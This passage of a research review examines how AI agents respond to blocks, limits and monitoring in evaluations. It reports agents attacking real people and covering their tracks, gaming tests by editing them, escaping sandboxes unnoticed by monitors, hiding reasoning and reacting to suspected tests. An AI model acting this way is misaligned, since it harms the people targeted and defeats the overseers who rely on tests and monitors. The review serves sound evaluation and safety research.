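The rankings change with grid size. Gemini 3 Pro leads on the smallest and largest grids but comes third on the middle one, and GPT-5 mini overtakes the larger GPT-5.2 on the largest. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that a weaker model can win when its strategy suits the conditions. They may be right, but with 50 games the standard error of each figure is about seven points, so chance could explain much of the change in rankings.

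The paper also reports a large gap between performance under nominal conditions and under stress, but it gives no table of results with every disturbance switched off. The closest comparison comes from tests that vary one disturbance at a time with the rest disabled. These used only five games per setting, so a single game changes the result by 20 points. Some of the results are evidence against the gap. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the test relocated it every ten steps, perhaps because being moved let it explore without effort.

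The disturbances follow a schedule, so their timing doesn't depend on the player's choices, and researchers can compare behaviour just before and just after a shift. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka made this kind of comparison for the moment a player picks up a key, but not for the changes in weather. The win rates they report therefore measure how well a model copes with an unstable world, and a model could cope by playing cautiously throughout.

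### Closing the route in steps

Other tests keep the task fixed and block the agent's approach. In *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), an agent answers questions by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Each question has at least two solutions that share no functions. The test disables the first relevant function the agent calls and returns a message saying it is unavailable, so every agent is blocked but can still solve the question another way. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1%, and four other models of that period also answered over a third fewer questions correctly.

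Part of the loss came from agents struggling to find the other route. When Wang and colleagues gave a Qwen model only the three functions it needed, the block had little effect on its score. A lower score after a block can therefore reflect poor searching as much as reluctance to change plan. Wang and colleagues also removed every working solution to see whether agents would stop. Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 tended to continue until it ran out of turns.

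*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 retail tasks of about 25 turns each, and the test can disable a chosen share of the routes to the answer while leaving at least one open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of tasks with nothing blocked, around 30% with one route left, and 11.36% when the remaining route was the longest. The last drop combines failures to find the open route with failures to complete it, since a longer route is harder to complete even for an agent that finds it at once.

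Liu and colleagues also varied the signal while blocking the same tools. A blocked tool returned an explicit error, returned a wrong value without warning, or was replaced by a similar tool that did a different job. The four models they compared did worst when the tool returned wrong values without warning. When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers prompted it up to five times to keep exploring, but this added less than five points for most models. That fits Lim and colleagues' trials, where a request to reconsider changed nothing.

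In a classroom experiment, students on a university AI safety course had four models write a Python function that sorted lists within a time limit. The limit tightened over four levels, and no honest program could meet it at the two strictest. The agents could edit every file, including the tests. Each model had 12 runs at the feasible levels and 12 at the impossible ones, with different threats and prohibitions in the instructions.

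No model cheated while an honest solution existed. At the impossible levels, GPT-5 mini cheated in all 12 runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick in 2. Because only one number in the task had changed, the obstacle convincingly explains the difference. But the effect depended heavily on wording. After the students removed dramatic language from the instructions and added a stricter prohibition to some of them, Opus 4 cheated once in 36 runs.

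The design makes it harder to tell when an agent changed its mind. The time limit was in the test file from the start, and one Gemini run's notes show that it expected its first attempt to fail. Such an agent could have planned to cheat as a fallback before it met the obstacle. Some agents also raised the limit because they thought it was a mistake, so the same edit could reflect different understandings of the situation.

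### Which of these comparisons do the cyber tests contain?

StealthBench, CyberPersistBench and the defended ranges in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* come closest to these designs, but they contain only some of the comparisons.

| Comparison | What it helps to separate | Harmless tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task with and without the obstacle | The obstacle's effect from the task's difficulty | Wang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Defended ranges; CyberPersistBench |
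| Obstacle in graded steps | A gradual decline from a sudden change in behaviour | Liu and colleagues; the sorting task | None |
| A route that is certain to remain | Failure to adapt from an impossible task | Wang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | StealthBench |
| Blind retries | Revision from luck | Verma; Aphale and Singh; *VRL-Bench* | None |
| An uninformative or mismatched signal | A response to the signal's content from a response to any prompt | Verma; Aphale and Singh | None |
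| Branches from the same point | The new message from everything that came before | Lim and colleagues | None |

The defended ranges vary the defender's position and underlying model, but these variations don't form a scale of increasing difficulty. StealthBench has no version of its rate-limit tasks without the limit.

For the strict sense of adaptation, the most important missing comparison is between a block and an equally inconvenient fault. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* came close to this comparison by accident in its two defended runs on the military network, but it had only one run against each defender, and the defenders had also changed the network in different ways.

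## How have models responded to limits set by their own developers and testers?

Developers and testers have a more pressing reason than benchmark builders to study how agents respond to blocks, because they have to control the agents. But most of their published tests measure how agents behave under a standing limit, a rule or barrier in force from the agent's first action. For example, a tester may list the machines an agent is allowed to attack, or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach, and then count how often agents break the limit. An agent can break the limit, or obey it for hours, without anyone noticing or stopping it, so the count doesn't show what the agent would do if caught. The best-documented case of an agent's behaviour after people caught it arose by accident.

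### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges and had run seven models on them, 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Both were normal in its cyber testing at the time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

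Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. The Mythos 5 figure may overstate how often the model starts such behaviour on its own, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left.

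In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people use. It proposed a change to a real open-source project, then used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer about the malicious code. According to AISI, when someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. SC Media adds that the agent tried to discredit the student from a separate account.

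This fits even the strict reading of adaptation to monitoring, because an ordinary fault, such as a failed upload, would have given the agent no reason to disguise what it had already done. The agent also considered a new identity, but this is weaker evidence because invented identities were already part of its approach. This was a single run, with no comparison run in which nobody objected, so it shows that a model can respond to detection this way but not how often one would.

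AISI's own detection of the incident provides no such evidence, because the agents had no chance to respond. Its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff ended every run within about an hour.

The limit that the agents broke was also partly unstated. AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or acting on the open internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed those instructions. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also wrongly made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, as happened in the students' sorting experiment. AISI has described another evaluation that it accidentally made impossible, in which a model tried to cheat by using an outside service to reach AISI's evaluation systems. But impossibility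 can't fully explain the July incident, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted outside the permitted limits.

### Replaying the incident

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real people. When an agent's context fills up, its scaffold replaces the earlier history with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary when the agent was about to submit its malicious change, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a second model simulated the outside world so that nothing reached the internet.

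This is the branching design that Lim and colleagues used, but with 25 runs of each version instead of one.

The added facts made no difference, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with all 16 statements in place. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. The instruction clearly had an effect, although with so few runs the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to about 31%.

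Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation. After about four added statements, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it kept attacking when it returned to the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently did the same. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that a model's answers are a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

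Across ten models, 58% of the replays did not continue the attack, and Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. But models that stopped typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place, so someone else would have had to undo them.

The study also found that Mythos 5 tended to find reasons to think its actions were allowed. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that allow a task to continue, but they did not have enough information about the training to confirm this.

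An agent may read a refusal correctly and then find a reason to disregard it, so a study of adaptation can't assume that an agent that receives a signal will change its plan. In the three runs where Mythos 5 attacked despite being told not to, the instruction was in its context.

But the replays still don't measure how the agent responds to detection, because the added text doesn't indicate that anyone has noticed the attack. The text concerns who would be harmed and what is allowed, and it appears in the summary as something the agent had learned earlier.

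### A hundred simulated challenges

AISI then built a larger test to find out whether the incident was peculiar to one model on one range. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which consists of 100 simulated security challenges, each with a list of permitted targets. The agent usually starts with a summary of many failed attempts and finds that it has internet access. A second model simulates all the results of the agent's actions, including replies from any outsiders it contacts. The score is the furthest stage the agent reaches, from looking into an outside project to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

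In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These are lower bounds, since some runs used up their budget at an earlier stage. AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of this activity. Järviniemi and colleagues later published results for eight models, with slightly different figures for Astra and Sol. They also examined the written reasoning of agents that didn't go ahead, to see why.

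| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
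| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their stated reasons differed. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would break the rules or hurt someone, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might therefore score worse without being any less principled, whereas greater skill would not obviously change Opus 5.5's decision. These reasons are self-reported, and many transcripts contained a mixture, so the table shows only tendencies. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more room.

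Four of the eight models attempted delivery in 1% of runs or fewer. These low rates are encouraging, but they may partly reflect the models' suspicion that they were being tested. Newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that the test concerned alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether better alignment or better recognition explains the improvement.

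In the simulations, a maintainer could block the agent by refusing the code. Astra sometimes tried again under a new identity, as Mythos 5 had considered doing in the real incident. However, an agent that gives up at the first refusal and one that tries three more times can reach the same final stage and receive the same score. Researchers could count the responses to each refusal in the existing transcripts, but the published rates don't include them.

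### Clearer limits and requests for permission

Souly and colleagues took the 10 scenarios that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs ending in an attempted delivery fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The original instructions already listed the permitted networks, which didn't include the public internet, so the added sentence only spelled out an existing limit. Much but not all of Astra's bad conduct in these scenarios therefore depended on the instructions leaving room for interpretation.

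In both these results and the replays, an explicit prohibition greatly reduced attacks, by Mythos 5 and Astra alike. Facts that only implied the prohibition had little effect on Mythos 5. In both experiments, though, the prohibition was in place before the run began. A model that obeys a rule at the start may still react badly when something enforces it ten hours later.

Astra also asked for permission, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. In the same 10 scenarios, it asked the operator about a specific action in 82% of runs. No operator was present, so the same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of all runs, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automatic.

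Asking is usually good conduct, as it was for the office agent with the refused file. The operator in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* similarly replied "continue" when the attacker paused for instructions. The agent was not told "no" in either case. The operator in Souly and colleagues' test never refuses a request, so the test can't show whether an agent would stop after a refusal, which would be evidence of acceptable adaptation, or look for another way round, which would be evidence of the kind developers fear.

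OpenAI's own testing ranks its two models in the opposite order. After a hacking incident that involved its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

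Both sets of results could be accurate, since the scenarios differ. In AISI's simulations, Astra usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which may have made it less careful, but it also attacked some targets that it had described as probably real. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in one setting does not establish reliability in others, and AISI's results illustrate why. Neither percentage should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

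### How often do models leave a sandbox?

Sandbox tests limit models with a barrier instead of a list of permitted targets. In November 2026 Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

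The difference between the first two is too small to mean much, but the drop from 39% is large. The drop is also consistent with AISI's simulations, where Mythos 5 broke the rules far more often than the Anthropic models that followed it. The newer models stayed within the sandbox in about 97% of scenarios, compared with 61% for Mythos 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so some of the restraint may not carry over to real use.

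Anthropic's rate measures how models respond to a gap in their restrictions, but not what they do after someone closes the gap or detects that they used it.

AISI's December 2026 study of monitoring reports a much higher figure for the same model because it measured something different. Taylor and colleagues told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert. The figure was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model from an undisclosed developer. But the monitor caught nearly all attempts at the hardest escapes, which required the most complex actions.

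These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, even though AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Write $A$ for a run in which the model makes an attempt and $S$ for a run in which it gets out without an alert. If every run without a refusal contained an attempt, then

$$P(S) = P(A) \times P(S \mid A) = 0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 0.16.$$

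Out of 100 runs, there would be 64 refusals, about 16 undetected escapes, and about 20 attempts that failed or raised an alert. This calculation assumes that the model refused as often in the weakest sandbox as it did across the whole test, because the 64% refusal rate covers all its runs.

The model escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it tried to escape, and in 16% of all runs where it was given this instruction. The 45% figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much protection the monitor would give if the model stopped refusing. The 16% figure reflects both the monitor's weakness and the model's reluctance, so it would fall if either the monitor improved or the model refused more.

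Comparisons between models can depend on whether success is measured per run or per attempt. Suppose an earlier model never refused and escaped unnoticed in 14% of its runs. Its per-run rate would be almost the same as that of Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 would be about three times as successful per attempt. The per-run figures alone would not show this large increase in ability, and the per-attempt figures alone would not show that Mythos 5.2 usually declined.

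Neither number estimates how often Mythos 5.2 would try to leave a sandbox without being asked. Anthropic's 3.1% is more relevant to that question. Neither number shows whether an agent adapts after being detected, because an attempt that raises an alert counts as a failure regardless of what the agent does next. The refusals are responses to the request itself and come before there is anything for the monitor to detect.

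### Does the agent know it is being watched?

A monitor that also read the model's reasoning might have caught more of these attempts, but 凤凰网科技 reports that this evidence is getting weaker too. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI found this only in tests that instructed the models to do it, and does not report how often it happens in ordinary use.

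Developers worry about this mainly because it makes harmful plans harder to catch, but it also makes adaptation harder to study. In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues needed Mythos 5's full reasoning to show that it had seen an instruction and argued its way past it. If the model had written less, they would have known that it stopped in 22 runs and continued in three, but they would have had little evidence of whether it had misunderstood the instruction or decided to ignore it.

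凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. This is more relevant to strategy change than a count of broken rules, but the difference may come from the model's initial plan rather than a change partway through. Jalilifard and colleagues (2026) found that some models inferred monitoring from its side effects and changed their behaviour, though models rarely noticed it. If noticing is rare, an average over all runs mostly describes agents that didn't know they were monitored, and even a strong response from the few that noticed would barely change the average.

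## What can make a result misleading?

Models rarely noticed the monitors in Jalilifard and colleagues' study, but the newest models often suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

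This kind of suspicion can distort any test of behaviour, but it is a bigger problem in a test of adaptation, where the agent has to work out why it was blocked. The office agent's "access denied" message already had several possible causes. If the agent thinks it is in a test, it may also conclude that the tester planted the message, and its next step will then depend on what it thinks the tester wants.

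### Suspecting a test and acting on it

A model can say it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 therefore used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how much awareness of a test had affected the model's behavior. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, the level at which the awareness connects to a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. These percentages don't measure whether the choices got better or worse.

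Researchers get better evidence by changing what the model believes than by comparing runs in which it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. If 96% of runs contain the suspicion, a hundred runs include only about four without it, and those four may be unusual in other ways, for instance because they ended early.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this for long tasks in which agents come across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. They compared the results with similar decisions that the same models had made in real use. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

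Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured did make a significant difference, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the stated objective was correct.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a result that at first seems to conflict with this. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it only went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and picked this one change to the prompt because it had been the most telling in earlier tests. The line also said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", so it gave away part of the objective. Fable 5.2 may simply be better than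 its predecessor at taking that hint.

### A safety test or a puzzle?

Awareness that a scenario is contrived can also make a model's behaviour worse. Google DeepMind ran Gemini on three public sets of tests. One contains 40 office-like tasks that conflict with ethical rules, such as completing patient records before an audit when some data is missing. Another lets the model blackmail an executive who is about to delete it. In the third, the model has to guess a number and can cheat by opening the file that contains the answer. A judge model then checked whether Gemini's full reasoning clearly recognised the scenario as contrived.

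Gemini's rate of unethical behaviour was hardly lower in those runs than overall, but this average combined two opposite tendencies. Gemini behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle (often explicitly a CTF) or for a simulation in which it should play along.

Google DeepMind is careful to say that this is an association and may not be causal. The number game illustrates the difficulty. The model has 15 guesses at a number between 1 and 1,024, and each "higher" or "lower" answer is wrong 30% of the time. By a standard result in information theory, an answer that unreliable carries at most

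$$1 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.7\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits},$$

so 15 of them supply less than 2 of the 10 bits needed to single out one number in 1,024. An honest player will usually lose. Gemini's cheating there may owe as much to the near-impossible task as to its belief that it was solving a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Google DeepMind ran for reference, mostly handled the three sets as intended, so the pattern may also be stronger in Gemini than elsewhere.

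Researchers disagree about how to treat bad behaviour in a model that believes its situation is simulated. Google DeepMind urges caution before calling such a model misaligned, since the same action would be more defensible in an actual game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, because Mythos 5's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were often invalid. For a developer deciding whether to trust an agent, Järviniemi and colleagues have the better argument. The maintainer Mythos 5 targeted in July was real, whatever the model believed, and Google DeepMind accepts that a model prone to "solve the puzzle" may do so in real use. Google DeepMind's caution applies more to estimates of how often a model misbehaves. If suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse, the rate of misconduct in deployment could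 be higher or lower than the rate in the test.

This is a particular problem for cyber tests, because many are capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises or closely resemble them. An agent that recognises the format will probably treat a block as part of the puzzle and look for a way round it. That is fine for testing what the agent can do, but it is poor evidence of what the agent would do if it were denied access to a file during office work, where the block isn't part of a puzzle.

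More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but Google DeepMind has found it very hard to get models to do anything surprising without some drama in the scenario. OpenAI uses several kinds of evidence. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, along with the shortcomings of each. It discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test. OpenAI has also started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured.

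### What malware analysts already knew

Security analysts have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox to see what it does, but a program that does nothing wrong there may still be malware. Some malware first checks for signs of a sandbox, and if it finds any, it crashes, stalls or imitates an ordinary program. It attacks only on a real victim's machine. Analysts call this kind of check a "red pill" and their own efforts to disguise the sandbox a "blue pill".

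In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) apply this experience to AI agents. They argue that whenever a system can observe the conditions of its test, those conditions become part of its input and can affect its behaviour. They don't claim that agents are malware or have stable goals, but they consider this effect plausible for an agent that works over many steps, can explore its surroundings with tools, and is under some pressure to appear safe. In a capability test, a model might instead be under pressure to do badly if it predicts that a high score will bring closer scrutiny, so a weak response to a block could be deliberate.

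In April 2026, AISI reported that it had run the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and taken some measures to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

The comparison with malware is limited because malware developers add a red pill on purpose, to help the program look harmless. An agent may have no such purpose, and Gemini's results show that recognising a contrived setting can make an agent look more dangerous than it would elsewhere. An evaluator who expects agents to behave like malware will look for hidden misconduct and may overlook misconduct that the test encouraged.

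Aonzo and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

- list what the agent can observe about its evaluator, and what it might gain by acting on it
- run the same tasks under several versions of the test software and report the worst result
- use "shadow executions", where the agent calls realistic services but its irreversible actions have no effect or wait for approval
- treat attempts to examine the test environment as a warning sign, and limit them
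- repeat their audits at unpredictable times after deployment.

Shadow executions resemble AISI's replays of the July incident, in which a second model simulated the outside world. Exploration is a better warning sign for an office agent than for an attacker on a cyber range, whose task is largely to examine its environment. The models that solved Zero Energy did so by forming and testing hypotheses about the network, so a rule against probing would have flagged nearly everything they did.

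Reporting the worst result requires many runs. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time under each of eight versions of the software, and the evaluator does ten runs of each. There is a 44% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 30% or more by luck. The evaluator would then report a worst case at least three times the true rate, and might look for a cause that doesn't exist.

### How much can ten runs show?

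Many of the results on cyber ranges come from about ten runs. A 95% confidence interval gives a sense of how far the true success rate could be from the observed one. If an agent succeeds in $x$ of $n$ independent runs, the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ of the exact interval satisfy

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

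If the true success rate were below the lower limit $p_L$, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time, as would a result at least as poor if the rate were above the upper limit $p_U$. When all $n$ runs succeed, $p_U$ is 100% and $p_L$ is $0.025^{1/n}$.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
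| Newer version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Clean solves of StealthBench's proxy-backoff task | 0 of 9 | 0% to 34% |

Three successes in ten runs could come from a model that rarely completes the range or from one that usually does. Twelve successes in twelve runs is much more informative, but a model that fails one run in five would still produce that result about 7% of the time.

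Comparisons between models are even weaker. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, their nine successes would still split 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time.

Adaptation is harder to measure than success because it is a difference between two rates. Suppose an agent changes its plan in 30% of runs without a detection signal and 50% of runs with one, which would be a large effect. To have an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a tester needs about 93 runs in each group. At $168, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those runs would cost roughly $31,000 for one model. This estimate assumes that every run in the signal group produces a detection, which a tester cannot count on when a live defender has to notice the agent first.

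Money limits how much testing can be done. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising computing costs and the pace of new releases are straining the people who evaluate frontier models. Testers can save some money with optstop, a tool released by AISI that continues an evaluation where the estimates are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. They can also branch from a point late in an episode, as in the replays of the July incident, to avoid paying to repeat the earlier steps.

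The intervals account only for chance. They assume that runs don't influence one another, which was not true of the July incident. They also apply only to the network and attacks that the testers chose. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports an AISI finding that one monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how testers selected the attacks. More runs with the same selection method would have narrowed the interval around that method's miss rate without showing how different the rate was under another method.

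### Budgets that are too small or too large

Most evaluations limit how much computation an agent may use. AISI found that raising the usual caps changes agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve. It had concluded from earlier work with Irregular that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. AISI allows 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, 40 times the cap on its suite of narrow tasks.

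A small token budget particularly disadvantages an agent that a defender has blocked. Working out what happened and finding another route takes tokens, so a budget that is large enough on an undefended network can run out halfway through a recovery. The test then records a failure, just as it would if the agent had given up. Time limits can have the same effect. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defender on the enterprise network mainly slowed the attacker down, and a six-hour limit could have made some of that delay look like successful defence.

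A large token budget can make an agent look more adaptive than it is. With enough tokens, an agent that keeps repeating the same approach can get past a block as often as one that works out what went wrong. Raising the budget makes success rates a more realistic measure of what an attacker could achieve, but a less useful measure of adaptation unless the tester also checks what the agent did differently.

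AISI reports progress at each level of token use, so readers can see whether an agent was still advancing when it ran out of tokens and can compare two models at the same level of use. These reports still don't show when something blocked the agent.

### The fictional company with a real domain

Irregular builds simulated organisations with invented names for its tests. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database undetected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company name its engineers picked matched a real web domain, which was obscure enough that their background check missed it. The environment also had internet access.

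The agent's instructions contained the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the agent attacked the real domain. Agents exploited weaknesses there, extracted credentials and got into a production database. In one run the agent strayed to another site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

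Those runs no longer tested what Irregular had designed. The real domain lacked several common protections, and Irregular says that most frontier models found it easy to exploit, so progress there is not evidence of skill at the intended scenario. Any defences in the simulated company also could not detect or block activity on a server outside it. An agent that targeted the outside server would have received no detection signals from them, so its trajectory might look like a very successful case of avoiding detection.

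The incidents had a negligible effect on average scores because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, but they make it harder to tell what the agents tend to do. Irregular argues that the models mistook the domain for part of the challenge, and that the incident provides little information about any particular model. That is plausible where the tester supplied the target's name, though the tester had also supplied the correct addresses and most agents used them. It is less convincing for the agent that moved on to a site with a different name.

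Testers can also mislead an agent directly. Anthropic describes four incidents in cyber evaluations that an outside partner had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent that concludes "none of this is real" under those conditions is repeating what its testers told it. Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion in AISI's July incident through its own reasoning. Counting how often models express that belief would not distinguish the two cases.

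Errors this rare are hard to find by reading transcripts. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who samples 100 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one. Irregular adds that its incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run, and that clients typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic used an automated scan to flag transcripts with signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

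Irregular disabled the scenario and now plans to recheck the domain names in its environments before each run, because people constantly register new ones. It also wants to agree each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its clients in writing. That would also help with less dramatic mistakes, such as the configuration error that gave agents on Zero Energy a foothold inside the network.

An agent may be able to take a shortcut even when the test environment works as intended. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent reaches its goal after being blocked, it may have found another way through the network or exploited a flaw in the test, and the success rate includes both cases.

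### When the test has a monitor of its own

UK AISI paused its cyber evaluations after the July incident and committed to three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, it reported that it had tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. It made these changes with support from the NCSC, then resumed most of its evaluation activity. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

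AISI had little choice after the incident, but the changes also affect the measurements. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some scenarios lose realism without it. An agent blocked by a simulated defender now has fewer ways to continue. If a newer model recovers from blocks less often than an older one did before October, the tighter controls may be the reason.

Nobody appears to have measured how live monitoring affects results, but some likely effects can be inferred. If the monitor refuses a single action and lets the run continue, the agent learns that it has been detected. It may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the simulated defender, which it has been instructed to beat, or from the tester, whom it should obey. Its next move is then counted as adaptation to the defender, even though the defender did nothing.

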